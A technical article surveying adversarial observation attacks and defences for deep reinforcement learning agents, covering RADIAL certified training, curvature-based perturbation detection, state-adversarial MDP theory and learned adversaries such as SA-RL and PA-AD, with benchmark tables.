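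With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and a perturbation budget of 0.1 per input, a unit that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ has a centre of 0.5 and a radius of (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. If the output is the first unit minus the second, interval bound propagation gives it a range of −0.9 to 0.5. The true range is −0.7 to 0.3, because no single perturbation pushes both units to the extremes that the wider range assumes. The computed range always contains the true one but is often wider.

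### A loss that keeps the ranges apart

RADIAL adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss, with a weight κ that Oikarinen and colleagues set to 0.8 for DQN:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{standard}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

For DQN, the penalty compares the action taken, *a*, with every other action *y*:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y D_y \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(x,y,\varepsilon) - \underline{Q}(x,a,\varepsilon) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_y\right)\right], \qquad D_y = \max(0,\, Q(x,a) - Q(x,y))$$

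The second factor is positive when the two ranges overlap or come too close. The first factor, $D_y$, weights the second by how much worse *y* is. In the example below, the agent chooses *up*.

| Action | Q-value | Range | $D_y$ | Overlap plus margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 | | | |
| Stay | 4.8 | 3.8 to 5.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| Down | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

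The ranges for up and stay overlap almost completely, but confusing them does little harm. The range for down doesn't overlap the range for up, yet it receives ten times the penalty because the gap between them is smaller than the required margin and confusing the two would be a serious mistake.

The size of the margin matters a great deal in some games. On RoadRunner, the unattacked return was 44,495 with a margin of half of $D_y$, 20,385 with a quarter, and 4,870 with three quarters.

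RADIAL trains a PPO controller on a pessimistic version of the PPO loss, which uses the lowest probability a perturbation could give to actions that turned out well and the highest it could give to actions that turned out badly. It doesn't try to keep the output ranges of different actions from overlapping, because a PPO controller with continuous actions has no separate output for each action.

### Why the optimiser stops mattering

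Suppose the lower limit for the preferred action $a^*$ is above the upper limit for every other action:

$$\underline{Q}(x,a^*,\varepsilon) > \overline{Q}(x,a,\varepsilon) \qquad \text{for all } a \ne a^*$$

When the inequality holds, no perturbation within ε changes the action. MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PGD may end at different points in the ε-box, but the inequality covers every point, so momentum can't help the attacker, and neither can more iterations, a better loss or full access to the weights. If the inequality holds at every step of a deterministic game, the attacked episode is identical to the unattacked one.

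An agent can check this while it plays. It receives only the perturbed observation, but the clean one lies within ε of it. So if the inequality holds around the received observation, the agent's action is the one it would have chosen without the attack.

The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the inequality holds. At a budget of 1/255, it was 98.1% for the RADIAL-trained DQN agent on BankHeist, 99.8% on Freeway, 89.4% on Pong and 99.4% on RoadRunner. For ordinary DQN agents, it was zero in all four games. On Pong, the RADIAL-trained agent has no guarantee at about one step in nine, so a better attack could still change its action at those steps.

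Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defence" because training can't certify observations the agent has not yet seen. The inequality has to be checked again for each new observation.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

The certification rate counts the steps an attacker might change, but not what those changes would cost. To estimate the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which needs no attack:

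1. At the current observation, compute the Q-values and their ranges.
2. Keep every action whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. An attacker can't force any of the others.
3. Take the action with the lowest Q-value among those kept, collect the reward and continue.

An exact version of GWC would follow every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues could run it only on a small task, scoring the first point in Freeway within 80 steps. GWC matched the exact result in every episode at three of five attack budgets. At the other two, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case reward in three. GWC is a good estimate but not a guarantee, because the action with the lowest Q-value doesn't always lead to the worst episode.

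The table compares GWC with the return under a 10-step PGD attack. SA-DQN is the robust training method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

| Game and agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | GWC, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 115 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 1,183 |
| Pong, A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | −17.9 |
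| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 23,820 |

The difference between PGD and GWC at the same budget shows roughly how much more damage a better optimiser could do. For the RADIAL-trained DQN agents, the two results are almost equal or within the noise, so momentum could add almost no damage at a budget of 1/255.

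For the ordinary A3C agents and for SA-DQN on RoadRunner, PGD did little harm, but GWC was at or near its minimum. Either PGD missed damaging perturbations that a momentum attack might find, or the interval bounds behind GWC are too loose to be informative, as they often are for networks not trained to keep them tight.

### Eight times the training budget

Oikarinen and colleagues took a trained DQN agent and continued training it for 4.5 million steps, gradually raising the perturbation budget ε from 0 to 1/255, or one grey level, over the first 4 million. Even a much smaller budget can badly degrade an ordinary agent. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Korkmaz's Nesterov attack reduced a DQN agent's return in Pong from 21 to −14 with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of 1/255.

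The ACADIA experiments used a perturbation budget of 8/255, which RADIAL's guarantees do not cover, so the momentum attacks did not break them. Robustness does extend somewhat beyond 1/255. At 5/255, the Pong agent still won every point and the RoadRunner agent kept about half its return. At 8/255 almost no robustness remained, so momentum increased targeted success at a budget where the training no longer protected the agent. Ali and colleagues did not test momentum attacks at 1/255, where the bounds imply that they should fail on nearly every step.

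Training at ε = 8/255 from the start would be difficult, because the ranges widen with ε and the penalty makes it increasingly hard for the network to tell actions apart. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) raises ε in phases. One version uses RADIAL until the agent's performance drops significantly, then switches to adversarial training, which trains the agent on perturbations found by an attack.

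When robustness is measured with an attack, the result can depend on the attack's optimiser. The damage an attack causes is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger attack may cause more. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested an agent that controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and was trained with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method for robustness. The agent's return was 3,412 under the Robust Sarsa attack and −1,296 under a learned adversary with the same budget.

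### Recognising a perturbed observation

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for a trace that the attack leaves in the loss. Their detector takes the observation it receives, *x*, and computes the cross-entropy loss *J* with the agent's preferred action at *x* as the label. It then takes a small step along the sign of the gradient *g*:

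$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x)$$

Here ε is a setting of the detector and has nothing to do with the attacker's budget. The statistic is the actual loss after the step minus the loss that a straight line would predict:

$$C(x) = J(x+\eta) - \left[\,J(x) + g^\top \eta\,\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H \eta$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so *C* measures how the loss curves along the step. *C* is negative when the loss ends up below its linear approximation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that *C* was negative and fairly constant during ordinary play, and clearly higher on attacked observations.

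To calibrate the detector, they record the mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation σ over an unattacked run. They then flag an observation when

$$|C(x) - \bar C| > t\,\sigma$$

and choose *t* so that a fixed share of clean observations, such as 1%, crosses the threshold. Suppose the mean is −0.10 and σ is 0.02, with *t* = 3. An observation with *C* = −0.12 is one standard deviation from the mean and passes. An observation with *C* = 0.01 is 5.5 standard deviations away, so the detector flags it.

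The check needs one gradient and two policy evaluations per observation, and no retraining. The formula as printed divides the step by the length of the gradient, so the step is longer when the gradient is small. The statistic therefore depends on the agent's confidence as well as the curvature.

### The proof, and what it leaves out

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen justify the detector by modelling the attacker as someone who minimises

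$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D(s)$$

where τ is the action the attacker wants and *D* is a convex penalty for moving away from the clean observation. They assume that no eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix of *D* exceeds *c*. For $D(s) = \tfrac{c}{2}\|s - s_0\|_2^2$, where $s_0$ is the clean observation, every eigenvalue equals *c*.

Let $s^*$ be a local minimum of *f*, and let *v* be the unit eigenvector of $\nabla^2 J(s^*,\tau)$ with the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$. At a local minimum, *f* can't curve downwards in any direction, so

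$$0 \le v^\top \nabla^2 f(s^*)\, v = \lambda_{\min} + v^\top \nabla^2 D(s^*)\, v \le \lambda_{\min} + c$$

and therefore $\lambda_{\min} \ge -c$. The loss at a perturbed observation can't curve downwards more sharply than the penalty curves upwards. Training the agent involves no such optimisation over observations, so nothing in the argument limits the curvature at clean ones.

Experiments, rather than the proof, show that clean observations have strongly negative curvature. The proof assumes that the attack reaches a local minimum, but sign attacks generally don't settle at one. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate this assumption.

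The proof has a further problem for networks whose outputs are linear within small regions. The cross-entropy loss is convex inside each region, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is never negative there, whether or not the observation is clean. The negative values of *C* in ordinary play must then come from steps that cross between regions. The detector may work well because of these crossings, but the proof doesn't cover them.

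### Detection rates for momentum attacks

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested Double DQN agents on seven games. The table gives the percentage of perturbed observations that the detector flagged at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | RiverRaid | RoadRunner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
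| Nesterov | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 100 | 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.0 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 |
| Elastic-net | 77.7 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 |

Momentum attacks were slightly harder to detect than FGSM, and the Nesterov attack was slightly harder to detect than MI-FGSM in every game except Pong. Detection dropped most on Boxing. The table doesn't include I-FGSM, so it is unclear whether the difference from FGSM comes from momentum or from iteration.

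Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net perturbations escaped detection most often. These two attacks come closest to the objective in the proof, so the proof can't explain the ranking. Both search for small perturbations, which may be harder to detect than those from attacks that use their whole perturbation budget.

The curvature statistic beat two simpler detectors in nearly every comparison. One of them, which measures how the loss changes under random noise, caught between 57% and 99.7% of the Nesterov perturbations, depending on the game, and did slightly better than the curvature statistic on Alien and Seaquest. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also found that when attackers knew about the detector, its detection rates fell but it still caught a substantial share of the perturbations.

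At an Atari agent's pace, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every seven seconds. It is unclear what the agent should do after an alarm. Schott and colleagues describe detection as a way to skip perturbed observations, which suits tasks where the agent doesn't have to act on each one. If the attacker perturbs every frame, an agent that skips 98% of them has almost nothing to act on. Detection would be more useful where the agent can stop safely or hand control to something else.

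### What does robust training cost?

RADIAL lowers scores in ordinary play more on some tasks than on others. On the four Atari games, the robust DQN agents scored about as well as standard ones. On ProcGen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, RADIAL lowered PPO's return on the training levels by 7% in Fruitbot, 14% in CoinRun and 24% in Jumper.

On unseen levels, the robust agents' loss in score was negligible in Fruitbot and CoinRun and about 9% in Jumper when the agents always took their most probable action. When they sampled actions from the policy instead, the robust agents scored about 10% lower on unseen levels in Fruitbot and CoinRun. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the ordinary PPO agent outperformed the RADIAL agent without an attack and at attack budgets up to 0.075, but fell far behind at 0.15.

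Korkmaz (2021) argues in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* that robust training moves an agent's weaknesses instead of removing them. The study tested Double DQN agents, some of them trained with SA-DQN with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find perturbations within that budget that changed the agent's action. The perturbations for the robust agents contained more gradual changes across the image and less fine pixel patterning than those for the other agents.

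Such perturbations don't contradict the certified bounds, because SA-DQN agents have these bounds at only some steps. Oikarinen and colleagues measured certified bounds at 60% of steps on RoadRunner. Freeway is harder to explain, because they measured 100% there and Korkmaz still found perturbations. Korkmaz trained separate agents, which may have had certified bounds at fewer steps.

Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much Q-value the agent lost by switching action. The robust agents' sensitivity was concentrated on far fewer pixels than the standard agents'. Korkmaz measured concentration by dividing the L1 norm of the sensitivity map by its L2 norm, a ratio that equals √*k* if *k* pixels matter equally. In Pong the ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to a drop from about 2,500 pixels to about four. Turning a pixel black can be a much larger change than 1/255,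 so these are weaknesses that the training was not designed to remove.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on changes that need no knowledge of the network, such as shifts, rotations, blur and brightness. At the main settings, nearly every change ruined the performance of both ordinary and robust agents on BankHeist and Pong, so the comparison shows little difference between them. The clearest exception was blur on BankHeist, which barely affected the SA-DQN agent but ruined the ordinary agent's performance.

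The stronger evidence against robust training comes from varying the size of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 grey levels made the robust agent collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. These shifts exceed the training budget of one level, so the collapse doesn't violate any bound. But a uniform shift of 3.1 levels is smaller than the 5 levels (5/255) at which some RADIAL agents withstood PGD. If Korkmaz's agent was comparable, PGD had missed a very simple harmful perturbation.

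Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only perturbations with a bounded norm, and they suggest extending it to brightness and contrast. Korkmaz's findings are a good reason not to treat a certified agent as robust in general, but they don't show that robust training fails against MI-FGSM within its budget. The evidence is less reassuring for attacks that compute perturbations on a different agent, since perturbations from ordinary agents also harmed SA-DQN agents in Korkmaz's transfer experiments.

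### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences have had little testing against momentum attacks. The most direct evidence still comes from Duan and colleagues, who found that retraining against PGD did not remove MI-FGSM's advantage over PGD.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) describes a defense that averages three corrected versions of each observation before the agent sees it. One version has small random noise added, another is the output of an autoencoder trained on clean data, and the third keeps only the main directions of variation in the data. The attack in the paper's experiments was one-step FGSM.

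He et al. tested two general-purpose detectors on attacked Atari observations and report that their newer, learned attack can evade both.

None of these defences bounds the agent's outputs over the whole box of allowed perturbations, so their measured robustness depends on which attacks researchers try. Oikarinen and colleagues point to a 2020 study that used stronger attacks to break 13 published defences for image classifiers. A defence that withstands FGSM may fail against ten iterations of PGD or MI-FGSM.

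## Does a stronger perturbation at every step give the worst outcome for the agent?

No. Momentum helps an attacker change the agent's action at one environment step, but the return depends on the whole sequence of actions. An attack that always forces the worst-looking action can do less damage than one that lets the agent play well for a while and then steers it into a state it can't recover from. Some attackers train a reinforcement learning agent to find such states. On simulated robots, these learned adversaries usually lower the return further than gradient attacks with the same budget. On Atari games, learning has worked best in combination with a gradient attack.

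### A trap that the Q-values hide

Suppose an agent has to get home. It makes decisions in three states and has two actions in each. The episode ends when it gets home or after 20 decisions, and there is no discounting.

| State | Preferred action | Q-value | Other action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the road to the bridge | 10 | Take a detour home, for a reward of 4 | 4 |
| Bridge | Cross and get home, for a reward of 10 | 10 | Step off into a ditch | 9 |
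| Ditch | Climb out and get home, for a reward of 9 | 9 | Wait in the ditch and lose 1 | 8 |

Suppose also that the attacker can force either action at every step. An attack that always forces the action with the lower Q-value sends the agent on the detour, where it earns 4 and the episode ends. A patient attacker leaves the agent alone at the start, then pushes it off the bridge and makes it wait in the ditch for the remaining 18 decisions, for a return of −18. By the agent's Q-values, each error the patient attacker forces lowers the expected return by only 1, while the detour lowers it by 6.

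The Q-value of 9 for stepping into the ditch assumes that the agent will climb out at the next step, an assumption that is wrong if the attacker is still there.

A better optimiser can make the greedy attack less harmful. If a weak version fails to change the agent's action at the start, the agent walks onto the bridge, where the attack can push it into the ditch and keep it there. If momentum makes the attack succeed at the start, the agent's return is 4 instead of −18.

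### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack, formalised this problem in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, rewards *R*, transition probabilities *p* and a discount factor γ. The state-adversarial version adds a set *B(s)* for each state *s*, which contains every observation the attacker may show the agent in that state. With an L∞ budget of ε, *B(s)* contains every observation that differs from *s* by at most ε in each coordinate. The agent acts on the false observation, but the environment transitions from the true state.

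For a fixed policy π, the lowest return the attacker can force from state *s* satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V(s')\right]$$

This resembles the Bellman equation for Q-values, with the attacker's minimum in place of the agent's maximum. On the right, $\tilde V(s')$ is the value of $s'$ if the attack continues, whereas the agent's own Q-values are computed as if it stops. In the example, $\tilde V$ is −18 in the ditch with 18 decisions left, so it is also −18 at the bridge and at the start. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct values.

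They also proved that the best attacker solves a Markov decision process of its own. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Because the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best attack. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises this construction to attackers who can alter other signals, such as the agent's actions, and shows that planning in the attacker's process takes polynomial time. Planning is still impractical when the states are Atari screens, because the number of possible screens is astronomically large.

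Another of the 2020 results limits how much damage the best attack can do. The loss in value is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R| \;\times\; D$$

where *D* is the largest change that any allowed perturbation can cause in the action distribution. It is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The MAD attack draws on this result, but an upper limit on damage doesn't imply that the largest change in action does the most harm. The limit is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of *D* is about 19,800, although no two values can differ by more than 200. The bound therefore says nothing unless *D* is below about 0.01.

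### Myopic attacks

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues call an attack myopic if it computes each perturbation independently, without planning for later steps. MI-FGSM and the Nesterov attack are both myopic because their loss depends only on the network's output for one observation. Carrying the accumulator from one environment step to the next doesn't change this, since it holds only past gradients. The Nesterov look-ahead anticipates the next update of the perturbation, not the next state of the game.

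Sun and colleagues sorted the usual attack losses into four groups, according to whether they lower the probability of the best action, raise that of the worst, minimise the Q-value, or change the action distribution as much as possible. For each group, they constructed a small decision process in which an attack can solve its own objective perfectly and still not be the strongest attack. A better optimiser such as momentum can't fix this. The proofs don't show how much weaker these attacks are than the strongest attack on real tasks.

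### Learned adversaries on simulated robots

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used the theory to build an attack. They trained a neural network with PPO to output a perturbation, which they clipped to the budget, and rewarded the network for lowering the victim's reward. This attack, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, does not need access to the victim's gradients.

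The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for PPO agents. PA-AD is Sun and colleagues' attack, which combines learning with gradients.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
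| Ant, 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

The attacks get stronger as they account for more of the future. MAD does not account for it, Robust Sarsa estimates the future return if the agent acts normally, and SA-RL learns what happens when the attack continues. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while SA-RL made it move backwards, which produced the negative returns.

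The comparison somewhat favours the parameterised attacks, because the Robust Sarsa result is the best of 30 trained value functions and the PA-AD result is the best of 50 trained adversaries. An attacker who trained only once would probably do worse. The experiments also leave out momentum, so they don't measure how far MI-FGSM would fall behind on these robots.

### Splitting the attack between a director and an actor

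SA-RL is much harder to train on images, because it has to choose a value for each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation. In PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), a learned director picks an action for the victim at each step, and the actor, a gradient attack that needs no training, searches for a perturbation that makes the victim take it. In Atari, the director therefore chooses among at most 18 actions. For a robot, the director outputs a set of torques, and the actor tries to bring the victim's output as close to them as possible. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director produces the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its part exactly.

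The experiments covered 13 combinations of game and agent, seven with DQN and six with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. Each return is an average over 1,000 episodes. The table shows six of the 13 combinations.

| Agent and budget | No attack | FGSM | Nesterov, 10 iterations | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN, 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN, 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
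| RoadRunner, DQN, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN, 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C, 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| Seaquest, A2C, 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | 1,752 | 4 |

PA-AD left the agent with the lowest return in all 13 combinations, though the Nesterov attack nearly matched it on Seaquest with DQN. PA-AD's actor used one-step FGSM, so choosing better targets lowered the return more than nine extra iterations with momentum did. SA-RL can plan in principle, but it did little or no harm because it couldn't learn an effective attack in the same number of training frames as PA-AD.

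The Nesterov attack beat FGSM in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied on Freeway, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of iteration, momentum and the look-ahead. Sun and colleagues tried decay factors of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, though they describe the difference as minor. At 0.01, the attack has almost no momentum, so most of the gain over FGSM probably came from iterating.

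Against agents trained for robustness, they ran every attack for 30 iterations, which makes the comparison between plain and momentum attacks fairer. The results went both ways at a budget of 3/255:

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Plain iterated attack | Nesterov | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 1,366 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 397 |
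| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 620 |

On RoadRunner, the Nesterov attack did less damage than random noise. It may have changed the agent's actions in ways that kept it out of worse situations, as in the bridge example. Its L2 steps may also have left much of the L∞ budget unused. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the returns alone.

### What does a learned adversary cost?

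A gradient attack needs no training and works from the first observation on any victim whose weights the attacker can read. A learned adversary has to train over many episodes with each new victim. Sun and colleagues trained their adversaries for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 5 million on Ant. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, training took about 1.4 to 1.5 hours for PA-AD and 1.8 to 1.9 hours for SA-RL. On Ant, it took 3.8 hours for PA-AD and 4.9 hours for SA-RL.

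Training the attack on the Atari DQN agents took 5 million frames, or at least 23 hours of play at normal speed. An attacker with a simulator and a copy of the victim can do this, but one who can only intercept a live robot probably can't, because the robot would behave strangely throughout the training.

Training an attacker is also unreliable. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, where the unattacked return is 4,472. With most combinations, SA-RL left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000. About a fifth of the PA-AD combinations brought it below 2,000.

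Once trained, however, PA-AD needs only one pass through the director and one FGSM step per perturbation, while MI-FGSM usually needs ten gradients. PA-AD could therefore be faster, which matters if the attacker has only a few milliseconds per frame.

### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained agents against their adversary. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeatedly updates the adversary with the agent fixed, then the agent with the adversary fixed. The best version gives the agent a recurrent network, because a single perturbed observation does not reveal the true state but a history of observations may help. This version also penalises large changes in the agent's action under small perturbations.

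On Ant, the lowest return across six kinds of attack rose from −872 for the ordinary agent to 3,765. Sun and colleagues later attacked the same kind of agent with PA-AD:

| ATLA-trained agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3291 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Walker2d | 3842 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
| HalfCheetah | 6157 | 4806 | 5058 | 2576 |
| Ant | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |

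ATLA agents had learned to withstand SA-RL, one approximation to the best attacker, but a different approximation, PA-AD, still broke the Ant agent. Training against PA-AD instead raised Ant's return under that attack from 220 to 2,986. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL, so testing only with a learned adversary can also make an agent look more robust than it is.

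Robustness tests now usually include learned adversaries. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) evaluates agents on the same four robots and budgets with the learned adversaries SA-RL and PA-AD, as well as PGD, MAD and Robust Sarsa, but it includes no momentum attack. On Breakout, He and colleagues' learned attack also did more damage than FGSM.

Gradient attacks are also still in use. In its main experiments, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a one-step attack through the critic under an L2 budget. The critic's estimate of future return guides the perturbation, so the attack needs no separately trained attacker.

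### Could momentum improve the actor?

Momentum looks better suited to PA-AD's actor than to an untargeted attack. Against a DQN victim, the actor performs a targeted attack, and momentum helped targeted attacks most in the ACADIA experiments. Sun and colleagues used FGSM for ordinary agents and PGD for robust ones, and they note that a stronger solver than FGSM could improve the results. None of the experiments described here uses momentum in the actor.

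A stronger actor also avoids the problem in the bridge example when a director guides it. A greedy attack can do less damage overall by changing the agent's action at the wrong moment, but a director can leave the agent alone by choosing the action the agent already prefers. If the momentum actor can force every action that FGSM can and some that it can't, the best director for it will do at least as much damage as the best director for FGSM. But a director that learns from limited experience might not find the better plan.

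The extra iterations would slow training. At the 1.3 milliseconds per gradient that Tekgul and colleagues measured for a Pong agent, 5 million training steps need about 1.8 hours of gradient computation with FGSM and 18 hours with ten iterations. An attacker could train the director with FGSM and switch to momentum afterwards, but the director would have learned to choose only targets that FGSM can reach. Any test would also need an actor that iterates without momentum, because iteration alone could account for any improvement.
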